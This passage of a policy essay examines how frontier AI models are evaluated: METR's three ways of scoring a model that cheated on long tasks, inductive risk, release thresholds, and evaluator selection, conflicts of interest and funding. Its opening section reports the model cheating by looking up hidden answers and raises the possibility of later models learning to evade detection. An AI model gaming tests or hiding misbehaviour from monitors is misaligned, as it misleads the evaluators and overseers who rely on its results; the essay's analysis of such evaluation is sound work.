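| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the range METR trusts |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* offers comparisons for these numbers. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both Anthropic models. A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle estimate, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

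The best way to count cheating depends on what the number is for. A company considering giving its programming work to the model should count cheating as failure, because a program that looks up the answers has not done the job. Someone worried about models breaking through restrictions has less reason to score the attempts as zero, since finding a hidden answer also takes skill. But scoring them as full successes probably goes too far, because stealing the answer to a 20-hour task may be much easier than doing 20 hours of work. Discarding the attempts also affects the estimate, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. This helps explain why the interval is so wide.

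METR published all three results and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It could have followed its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and published 11.3 hours with the other results in a footnote.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but anyone who accepts it is relying on METR's judgement about that evidence rather than on METR's own test.

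METR also had to decide what the cheating meant. It found the episode somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is coherent, but a sceptic could ask what result would count as good news. METR answers that outsiders cannot settle the matter by testing a model shortly before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

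### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. The classic argument is in Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People would want much stronger evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. That is because they believe a death is much worse than a broken belt, which is a moral belief, not a scientific finding.

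Heather Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that the problem arises even when scientists record their data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rates. Calling an unclear slide cancerous could contribute to needless regulation, while calling it healthy could leave people exposed to dioxin. Maine weakened its water-quality standards on the basis of one re-examination, which industry had sponsored.

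METR faced a similar choice between the risk of understating what GPT-5.6 Sol can do and the risk of overstating it. METR could not determine from the data which mistake would be worse.

One reply is that evaluators should report a probability and let others decide whether it is high enough to act on. Rudner anticipated this, arguing that announcing a probability of 10% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. This doesn't seem to follow, because a person can be 10% confident of something without accepting any further hypothesis. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. The defence rests partly on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results.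 An evaluator who writes "low risk", or gives one number where a wide range would be more honest, has made a choice that could change what officials do.

Douglas's more practical objection to relying on probabilities is that scientists often cannot estimate how much an early choice of method affected their result, so they cannot include that effect in the final margin of error. METR could recalculate one score under three rules because it had the records. Working out what would have happened with different tasks and more time would have been much harder, and METR believes that even the exact wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat.

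Douglas insists that values can help decide how much evidence to require but can never replace it. An evaluator who greatly fears a catastrophe may reasonably ask for stronger proof that a model is safe, but must not record a failed task as a success in order to help the case for slowing AI down.

### How the costs of error set the threshold

A simple rule shows how much a release decision can depend on values. Let p be the probability that a model would cause serious harm if released. Let C1 be the loss from holding back a harmless model, and C2 the loss from releasing a harmful one. Assume for simplicity that correct decisions cause no loss.

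Holding the model back is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Releasing it is a mistake only if the model is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C2. Holding back is the better choice when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which is the same as:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose two evaluators agree that the probability of serious harm is 10%. The first thinks a wrongful release would be 20 times as bad as a wrongful delay, so she would hold the model back if the probability of harm were above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The second thinks it would be only four times as bad, so his threshold is 1/5, or 20%, and he would release the model. They reach opposite verdicts even though they agree about the facts.

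They would both release it at 3% and hold it back at 25%. Their values lead to different decisions only if the estimate falls between 4.8% and 20%. Officials can use that range to see whether they need to settle an argument about values before they act.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer how someone weighs the two errors from the risk they accept. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of serious harm is treating a wrongful release as nine times as bad as a wrongful delay, perhaps without realising it. Institutions make such choices too. Douglas points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while the justice system lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

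The rule is less helpful with possible catastrophes. If a wrongful release would be a thousand times as bad as a wrongful delay, the threshold is about 0.1%. Current tests cannot show that the probability of a catastrophe is below 0.1% rather than around 1%, especially since it is hard to predict how a model will behave outside the settings it was tested in. The verdict then depends mostly on C2 and on what the evaluator believed before the test. This may be why people who fear extinction and people who do not can read the same evaluation and both feel it confirms their view.

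Real decisions are also more complicated than the rule, because a developer can release a model with extra safeguards or to a few customers first. A delay mainly hurts the developer and its customers, while a harmful release may hurt people who have never used the model. It is hard to see why an evaluator should be the one to weigh these groups' interests against each other.

### Separating assessment from management

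Regulators of toxic chemicals faced this problem decades ago. US agencies were in bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and some critics feared that policy was distorting the science. Congress called for a study, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983).

The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to work out how a hazard affects people's health. Risk management weighs the possible responses, taking account of economic, social and political concerns. For AI, assessment would cover measuring and estimating risk, and management would cover judging whether that risk is acceptable and permitting a release.

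The committee wanted agencies to keep the two clearly distinct in their thinking and in their documents, but it rejected moving assessment to a separate organisation. It thought this would make assessors slower to give regulators what they needed, and it found no clear evidence that one structure worked better than another. Douglas also argues against cutting scientists off from decisions, because they may be the only people who can see what might go wrong. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and one of them, Hans Bethe, worked out that the chance was negligible.

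The committee also accepted that assessment involves policy choices of its own. For example, scientists estimating the effect of a small dose of a chemical often have data only on large doses, and the evidence may not show which mathematical model to use to extrapolate. The committee proposed guidelines that would settle such choices in advance for all cases, with some flexibility for unusual evidence. It also wanted assessors to explain in writing why they had drawn one inference and not another, and independent scientists to review the most important assessments.

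Guidelines of this kind would suit AI evaluation. One could set out how to count cheating, and another how much more evaluators should assume a determined criminal might get out of a model than they did in a few days. If the same rule applied to every developer, nobody could choose it after seeing which company it would help.

Andrew Freedman of Fathom supports a version of the separation that does use different organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government would set standards and licensed private organisations would verify whether AI systems met them, so that "the builder, tester, and standard-setter are three separate entities". The 1983 committee's worry about distance may matter less here, because government agencies have few AI experts to lose and much of the aim is to stop developers from assessing their own systems. However,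 in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman see an important role for markets but question whether markets are enough on their own.

The case for neutral measurement has some force, because people who disagree about how fast AI should move can still agree on the need to measure how fast it is moving. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, argues that nobody can yet do this, whatever pace they want.

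In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl objects that it is "fanciful" to hope, as Freedman does, that such a scheme could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Vaccines are safe, he says, but the facts have not protected them from politics, and Freedman does not explain how AI testing would avoid the same problem.

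This has already happened to some extent with AI. At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump said that the people who had warned of climate change and promoted the "Russia hoax" were the same people now saying that AI would kill everyone. In *AI safety warnings are not confined to one group of people*, Tuquero (2026) checked this claim and found that the loudest recent warnings had come from industry leaders. But listeners who already believed Trump had a reason to dismiss the warnings without looking at the evidence, and a more accurate test would not have helped much.

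Scholl is right that no arrangement of organisations can make people accept a finding. The argument from inductive risk makes insulation look even less realistic, because some value judgments are part of the measurement itself. Presenting evaluators as a source of pure fact would mainly make those judgments harder to notice.

Separation can still make it clear who decided what, as it did with saccharin. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener after studies linked it to cancer in rats. Congress passed a law to keep it on the market, with a warning label that mentioned the cancers in laboratory animals. Legislators did not have to dispute the rat studies to block the ban, and voters could see who had made the decision. Later research suggested that the cancers had little bearing on humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The assessors had also made a choice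 when they inferred a risk to people from studies of rats, which is why the 1983 committee wanted assessors to explain such inferences in writing.

### Rules for drafting

A law or contract should set its thresholds before testing begins and define them precisely enough that two evaluators with the same results would reach the same verdict. "Unacceptable risk" is too vague. A better clause would require a developer to delay a release if the model completed more than a stated share of a named set of hacking tasks, and would specify how to score attempts in which the model cheated.

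The White House, by contrast, does not plan to publish its testing framework and has not said which models it covers. According to an Axios report relayed by Techdirt, developers can voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, and the government tests the models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models on published questions, and some of the questions might help criminals. The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests a compromise in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as biological or hacking datasets. Similarly, a government could publish the threshold but keep the questions secret.

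Thresholds will need frequent revision, since models may outgrow a test as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Changes should normally apply only to untested models, so that no one can change a threshold after seeing a result. If an evaluator discovers a danger the rules don't cover, an official who answers to the public should decide how to respond and publish the reasons.

Each report should also name whoever set the thresholds it applies, as METR did when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's threshold may be sensible, but the company would bear much of the cost of a delay, while most of the harm from a dangerous release could fall on others. The 1983 committee noticed a similar imbalance in chemical regulation. Businesses could estimate fairly precisely what a rule would cost them, but nobody could name the people whose lives it would save. If a legislature or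 agency sets the threshold, it should say roughly how much worse it considers a wrongful release than a wrongful delay, so that people who disagree can challenge a specific judgment.

Finally, evaluators should report their results under rival assumptions, as METR did with its three scores, and say whether the differences affect the verdict. They might report that a model crosses the threshold only if cheating counts as success, or that a 10% estimate justifies a delay only for those who consider a wrongful release more than nine times as bad as a wrongful delay. Officials would then have to choose openly which assumptions to accept.

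Evaluators can report results under too many methods. A report with forty versions of every result would be unreadable, and the developer would quote the most flattering one. The rules should therefore name one main method in advance, and evaluators should add only the alternatives that would change the verdict. To stop evaluators from considering only the methods they find plausible, a scheme could let the developer and one of its critics each nominate an alternative.

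## Selecting evaluators and handling conflicts of interest

Even precise rules leave evaluators some discretion, so whoever chooses the evaluators has some influence over the findings. At present, developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic picked Accenture and METR, and OpenAI picked its four partners. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of the visiting team.

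### Ways to choose

A developer that chooses its own evaluator knows which outsiders have the skills, will trust them with its secrets, and can start quickly. But even without choosing a compliant evaluator, it can pass over the organisation most likely to embarrass it, and the others will notice that being critical can lose them work. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business before the 2008 crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

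Contracts can make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with contributors from evaluators, universities and think tanks, recommends standardised terms of engagement. A developer could then no longer favour whichever evaluator accepts the narrowest contract, though it could still favour one with a reputation for leniency. Under American financial regulation, a listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change and describe any recent disagreements with the old auditor, who must say whether it agrees with that account. A similar rule for AI would let outsiders see which evaluators a developer had dropped.

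If the developer has to pick from an approved list, whoever keeps the list gains influence. Strict admission may protect the organisations already listed from competition, while lax admission lets the developer choose the most lenient evaluator. On the related question of who should design the tests, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes nine criteria and a two-step process for finding organisations that are both capable and suitable. That distinction also applies to choosing evaluators, because a very capable organisation can still be the wrong choice for a particular developer. The paper also recommends brokering relationships between evaluators and companies, which might help listed newcomers that developers don't know.

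A public body could assign evaluators to developers. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate certain complex securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never created the board. An assigned evaluator has less need to please the developer but may want to please the officials who assign the work. A government that wanted a model released quickly, or wanted to punish a company, could choose an evaluator to suit that aim. An independent intermediary would be a milder version of this approach. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) describes an earlier proposal for independent reviewers to handle researchers' requests to evaluate models, partly to ease the concern that companies select their own evaluators.

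When evaluators are assigned at random, nobody picks them directly, so influence shifts to whoever decides which names go into the draw. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a scheme that included random assignment. Random assignment is harder in AI evaluation because the field is small and specialised. A draw open to everyone might send a firm that benchmarks legal work to test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, while a draw among biologists might contain only two or three names. An embedded team also needs time to learn a developer's systems, so frequent draws would waste much of what it had learned. A draw every two years or so within each specialism seems workable, if the developer can object to a name only for a stated reason.

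Using several evaluators in parallel reduces the influence of each. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once in the long term.

Evaluators can correct each other only where their work overlaps. OpenAI's four partners mostly study different questions, so there is no particular reason to expect Goodfire to find a sign of subversion that Apollo overlooks. Developers can also give evaluators different terms. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* explains that Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but reserves the right to approve reports from new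 firms. A developer with these terms could give the most sensitive questions to new firms.

Adding evaluators also changes how often someone raises an alarm. If three evaluators would each wrongly flag a harmless model 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them flags it is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The scheme is therefore much stricter than using a single evaluator if any one of them can hold up a release, and much laxer if the developer can choose which one to believe. The designers need to decide in advance what happens when evaluators disagree.

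As long as evaluation is voluntary, these alternatives can work only if developers agree to stop choosing their own evaluators. They could start by letting the independent board committee described in the White House accord appoint the evaluators, much as board committees appoint the auditors of American listed companies. If evaluation becomes compulsory, the best arrangement is probably to pick an evaluator by lot within each specialism for one assessment that overlaps with the others, and to let developers invite more evaluators.

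### The field's own rules

The most prominent demands come from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. More than 100 people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Jefferson Public Radio later put the number at more than 200. The signatories want all frontier developers to embed evaluators, who would examine serious incidents and the companies' training, oversight and safeguards as well as the models. Their demands include the following:

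- Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest.
- Frontier developers should not own or govern them, and the evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the developers.
- Evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings.
- Developers should embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and encourage them to share where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
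- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and developers should help them to be.

The signatories also suggested that every evaluation group should get the same access as the company's own safety employees.

Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a compulsory wait, or cooling-off period, for people moving between industry and audit roles in either direction. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

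Several kinds of dependence need separate rules. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns about evaluators who rely on regular contracts from a single AI company, hold shares in one, or receive bonuses linked to its financial performance. The international ethics code for accountants already addresses reliance on one client by requiring extra safeguards when a client of public importance provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running.

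An AI evaluator would find that limit hard to meet. If all its income comes from fees paid by n developers, its largest client must provide at least 1/n of that income. With six frontier developers, that is 16.7% even if the evaluator works for all of them and they pay equally. It could stay under 15% only with money from governments, donors or other customers. According to The Indian Express, one measure under discussion would protect trade secrets by barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This restriction is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would leave many evaluators with a single frontier client and make the limit even harder to meet.

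The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it, explains how it applies the standard's rules on conflicts of interest. It asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no money for others, and it discloses which in its public reports. It never takes funding that depends on the results, and it doesn't let AI developers control its research through money or a role in the organisation. It also discloses other potential conflicts relevant to an assessment.

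Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises these rules in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that the standard is too lenient about ties to family and friends, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator named Andy co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

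The example is deliberately absurd, but some of the gaps it exposes would be easy to close. The forum could forbid evaluators from discussing a job with a company they are reviewing, with almost no loss of expertise. It could also require them to declare what their close relatives own. Tracing donors' investments would be harder, as the dispute about Moskovitz's Anthropic shares showed. Bak-Coleman also says that AEF-1 cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. He is probably right, but the same is true of any policy that binds only evaluators, because the developer controls the invitations. The remedy is a legal right of access or an assignment that the developer cannot cancel.

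Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An evaluator's published list of conflicts is therefore most useful to someone who can choose a different evaluator.

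### Accenture and METR under the same tests

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, the day the open letter came out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead a team that tests models and their safeguards and assesses alignment. Anthropic is paying for the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", but it believes that pooled or government money should fund such work in the long term.

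Both companies also expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in embedded evaluation, while the joint press release from Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety. Neither describes it as a fee for evaluating Anthropic.

Anthropic and Accenture were already in business together. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that they run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic's description of the partnership offers Accenture's customers a "ready-made bench of Claude experts". The companies also launched a joint product to help heads of IT put Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at the centre of their software development.

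On any ordinary reading, this counts as other significant commercial business, so the appointment fails that part of the letter's test. It seems to pass the other parts, since nobody has reported that Anthropic owns or governs Accenture, or that the payment depends on the findings.

Anthropic could influence Accenture even as a small client. Accenture's annual revenue is about $70 billion, from about 9,000 clients, so even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be roughly 0.3% of revenue. Enron was also a small client for Arthur Andersen. In 2000 it paid Andersen about $52 million, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and more than half of that was for work other than the audit. But the fees mattered much more to the Houston office that handled Enron. Anthropic's share of Accenture's total revenue therefore matters less than how much Faculty and the people who run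 the joint group depend on Anthropic.

Accenture helps to sell Claude, so a finding that Claude is unsafe could put off Accenture's own customers. That conflict of interest would matter even if Anthropic never threatened anyone. Since 2002, American law has addressed this kind of problem by barring auditors from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit.

There are still good reasons to want Accenture's help. Faculty has tested models for other leading AI companies, and Accenture can supply more staff than a nonprofit could. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will work with other developers. Faculty may well find problems that Anthropic's employees missed. But as long as the joint business continues, Anthropic should call Faculty a contractor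 and not count its work as an independent check.

METR is almost the opposite case. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, as Tom's Guide notes, but some of its staff have close personal ties to Anthropic's leaders. The letter's specific minimum conditions cover ownership, business and payment, so METR appears to meet them. Only the general duty to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts would apply to personal ties.

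| Test | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer own or govern it? | None reported to | None reported to |
| Does it have other significant business with Anthropic? | Yes, a joint business group and product | None reported, though it uses free model access |
| Does Anthropic pay for the evaluation? | Yes | No |
| Does payment depend on the findings? | No sign of it | It takes no payment |
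| Do its staff have close personal ties to Anthropic's leaders? | None reported | Yes |

A strict rule against business ties would exclude Accenture, and a strict rule against personal ties might exclude much of METR. Applying both might leave hardly anyone to appoint. It may be better to ask both organisations one question in common. Their conflicts of interest differ, so an answer they agreed on would be more convincing than either report alone. Anthropic should not choose that question.

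Most formal rules on personal ties cover spouses, close relatives and recent employers. They leave out old housemates and university friends, partly because nobody could list every friendship in a field this small. An organisation like METR could still keep the people with the closest ties to a developer from drafting or approving its conclusions about that developer, and say so in the report.

### Recusal, divestment and cooling-off periods

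Conflicts of interest are common because people learn how frontier models work mainly by building them. Many of those who know enough to evaluate a developer have worked for one, own shares in one, or would like to be hired by one. Each of the three standard remedies reduces the expertise available.

Recusal means stepping aside from a particular case. US federal employees, for example, should generally stay out of matters involving an organisation they worked for in the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Recusal suits friendships and former jobs, because someone with friends at Anthropic can still evaluate OpenAI. But the evaluator loses that person's help with the company they know best. It can keep some of their knowledge if they brief the team in a recorded conversation at the start and then have no part in the conclusions.

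Recusal works less well when an evaluator owns shares in an AI company. Someone who owns Anthropic shares has a reason to go easy on Anthropic and to be hard on OpenAI, since the two compete for customers and investment. This person would have to step aside from almost every important case.

The usual remedy for an evaluator's shares in a developer is divestment, or disposing of them. If an engineer owns $3 million of a developer's shares and a damaging report would lower their value by 2%, an honest report costs the engineer $60,000. Selling the shares removes the incentive to soften the report, but shares in private companies are hard to sell. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't cash out their equity until a certain period has passed. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the investments without telling the owner, doesn't help while everybody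 knows that it still holds the same unsellable shares.

Developers could offer to buy back the shares of people who leave to become evaluators, at a price fixed before any evaluation begins. Even so, these people would give up any future rise in value to take a job that probably pays much less. A strict divestment rule would therefore tend to exclude recent senior employees of the most successful companies, who may know the most about current training methods. The US government reduces a similar burden on its own officials by letting those who must sell assets defer the capital gains tax.

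Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest from past and future jobs. A wait before joining an evaluator gives old loyalties time to weaken, but knowledge of training methods dates quickly, and some of it may be of little use after a year. A wait before joining a developer stops evaluators from using a report to win a job there, but it also makes evaluation less attractive, particularly to young researchers who might otherwise spend a few years in it before moving into industry. The evaluator's funder could pay people during the wait, but this would make every appointment more expensive.

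An evaluator in California, where METR and many AI companies are based, probably couldn't enforce a cooling-off clause against its own former staff, because state law voids most contracts that stop people from taking another job. A statute could impose an enforceable cooling-off period. American auditing law instead puts the burden on accounting firms, which may not audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. Copying this rule directly would be a mistake, because a developer could get rid of a troublesome evaluator by hiring one of its staff. Penalising the developer and leaving the evaluator in place would be safer.

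Organisations can face the same temptation as a person with a job offer. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator whose investors might welcome such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer. The letter's ban on ownership applies only after a sale. Evaluators should at least have to disclose takeover talks with a company they are reviewing, and should pause the review until the talks end.

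These remedies can allow exceptions. When the US Food and Drug Administration needs an advisory committee member who has a financial conflict, it can grant a waiver and publish the reasons. AI evaluators could do the same for people with rare skills, so long as somebody outside the evaluating organisation approves the waiver.

### Whether to select for diversity of belief

The rules on money and careers would not exclude an evaluator with no financial or personal ties to the developer, even if it employed only people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, or only people who regard that idea as science fiction.

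One reason to choose evaluators with different beliefs is that people who think alike may share blind spots. Suppose two evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If they always miss the same things, it is still 20%, and the second evaluator has added only expense. Evaluators who are sceptical about AI risks might ask whether an alarming result came from an artificial test, while more worried colleagues might insist on trying harder to draw out what the model can do.

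The other reason is public trust, because a report that a known sceptic and a known pessimist both signed would be harder to dismiss than one by people who all belong to the same movement. The AI Evaluator Forum letter partly addresses this by asking developers to incorporate "differing viewpoints".

Balancing evaluators' views could be unpleasant in practice, however, because somebody would have to ask candidates what they believe and sort them into camps. People hired for an opinion also have a reason to keep it, since they might lose their places if the evidence changed their minds. Equal numbers from each camp would mislead the public on a question where the evidence strongly favours one side. A developer could also appoint someone who never finds anything worrying and claim that this provides balance.

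American advisory committees show some of these difficulties. Since 1972 the law has required their membership to be fairly balanced in the views represented, but courts have struggled to enforce this because it is unclear which views count. In 2017 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, citing independence, barred scientists who held grants from the agency from its advisory committees. Critics saw this as a way to replace academics with people friendlier to industry, and the agency abandoned the policy in 2020 after losing in court. Officials who disliked METR's views could write a similarly neutral-sounding rule barring anyone with a grant from a safety charity.

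Mixing people with different beliefs also doesn't necessarily bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, and had them discuss each other's arguments for weeks (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). They learned more about where they disagreed but remained far apart on the long-term danger. A mixed evaluation team should expect a similar result, so its designers shouldn't require it to agree on a single verdict before publishing.

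The National Academies normally exclude people with a conflict of interest from their committees. They treat a strong point of view as a possible bias, which does not automatically disqualify anyone but which other members should balance. For AI evaluation, this approach would mean strict rules on evaluators' financial ties and recent jobs, but no test of any individual's beliefs.

Evaluators could instead disclose the assumptions that affect their conclusions. Before testing, they could state how likely they think serious harm is, how much worse they consider a wrongful release than a wrongful delay, and what result would change their minds. These questions are narrow enough that nobody has to be asked about their politics, and readers could compare the answers with the verdict.

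Whoever appoints the evaluators could look for a mix of disciplines and institutions. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, which Jefferson Public Radio describes, call for expertise in fields such as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety. Few organisations have all of this expertise, and Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia to fill the gaps. Nonprofits, commercial firms and university departments also depend on different sources of money. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that each evaluator's own funding should be varied too, with no single funder as its "linchpin".

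Choosing evaluators for a mix of disciplines and institutions is safer than choosing them for a mix of beliefs, but it is only a rough substitute. A biologist and a security researcher may have read the same books and completed the same fellowship, and a university department may rely on the same donor as a nonprofit. The appointing body should check for such overlaps. It should also let members of a mixed team publish signed dissents, because a negotiated text could easily hide the disagreements the mix was meant to bring out.

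## Paying for evaluation

Changing who picks the evaluator helps less if the developer still pays, because the evaluator can worry about losing business even if the developer asks for nothing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that auditors with an unfavourable report have to wonder whether their business is "going to dry up".

The money could come from the developer, philanthropic donors, a government, a common pool that developers pay into, or insurers. Funders have different interests in an evaluation, so each source of money tends to distort it differently.

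### Developers

Companies normally pay their own auditors, and Anthropic's contract with Accenture follows that model. Its advantages are that the company that creates the risk pays to have it checked, and that the money can arrive within weeks. The main fault is that the developer, as the customer, can hire a different evaluator.

Credit rating agencies show how much damage can result when evaluators are paid by those they evaluate. Until about 1970, agencies such as Moody's sold their ratings to investors who wanted to know which bonds were safe. They then began charging the companies and governments that issued the bonds, partly because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. For a long time this seemed to do little harm, because there were so many issuers that no agency depended heavily on any one of them.

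That changed when banks began packaging thousands of mortgages into securities. A few large banks created most of these securities, and each gave the agencies a lot of work. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies, learn what rating each was likely to give, and hire the most generous. The agencies it turned down earned little or nothing. Scholl writes that if an agency's employee thought a security did not deserve the top rating, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor.

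The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to study the 2008 crisis, found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Of the mortgage securities that received that rating during the year, 83% were later downgraded. The rating agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so issuers shopping for favorable ratings explains only part of the failure.

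Shopping can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one evaluation, because tests are imperfect, and that different evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. A developer that commissions one evaluation and publishes the result gets an undeserved pass 20% of the time. If the developer may try three evaluators and show only the best result, it fails only when all three catch the problem, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. The chance of at least one pass is therefore:

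1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, or about 49%

With five evaluators, it is 67%.

A pass is also weaker evidence of safety if the developer shopped around for an evaluator. Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and that any one evaluation passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A model that passed its only evaluation has an 18% chance of being unsafe. If its developer had three tries at getting a pass, the chance is about 33%, although the published report may look the same. In practice, evaluators often make the same mistakes, so trying several helps the developer less than this example suggests. But a developer can also improve its odds of a pass by choosing evaluators whose methods suit its model.

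The remedy is to stop developers from hiding failed attempts. In 2008 the three largest rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge banks for preliminary reviews of home-mortgage securities whether or not the banks then hired them, and to disclose which securities they had reviewed. A similar rule could require AI developers to register each evaluation before it begins, pay the full fee whatever the result, and disclose every outcome. In the example above, an unsafe model would pass all three evaluations only 0.8% of the time.

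Registered evaluators still hope to be hired again. To remove that incentive, a scheme must have someone other than the developer pay or choose the evaluator.

### Would competition make evaluators better?

Fathom wants the licensed verifiers in its scheme to form a "competitive marketplace". Scholl thinks competition would discourage them from checking thoroughly. They would have to meet the government's minimum rules to keep their licences, but beyond that their customers would mainly want a fast, cheap service, and "anything else is bad business", he writes. A verifier that spent an extra month looking for dangers would lose work to one that didn't.

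He also doubts that the threat of punishment would help much. A strict rating agency would have lost customers immediately, while a lax one faced penalties only about a decade later, and they were never large enough to threaten its survival. The accountants of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000.

Scholl does not expect buyers to insist on strict checks either. People who buy a building want strong fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. But some AI customers might be happy with a lightly checked model, because they would not bear all the harm it could cause. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology told policymakers that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

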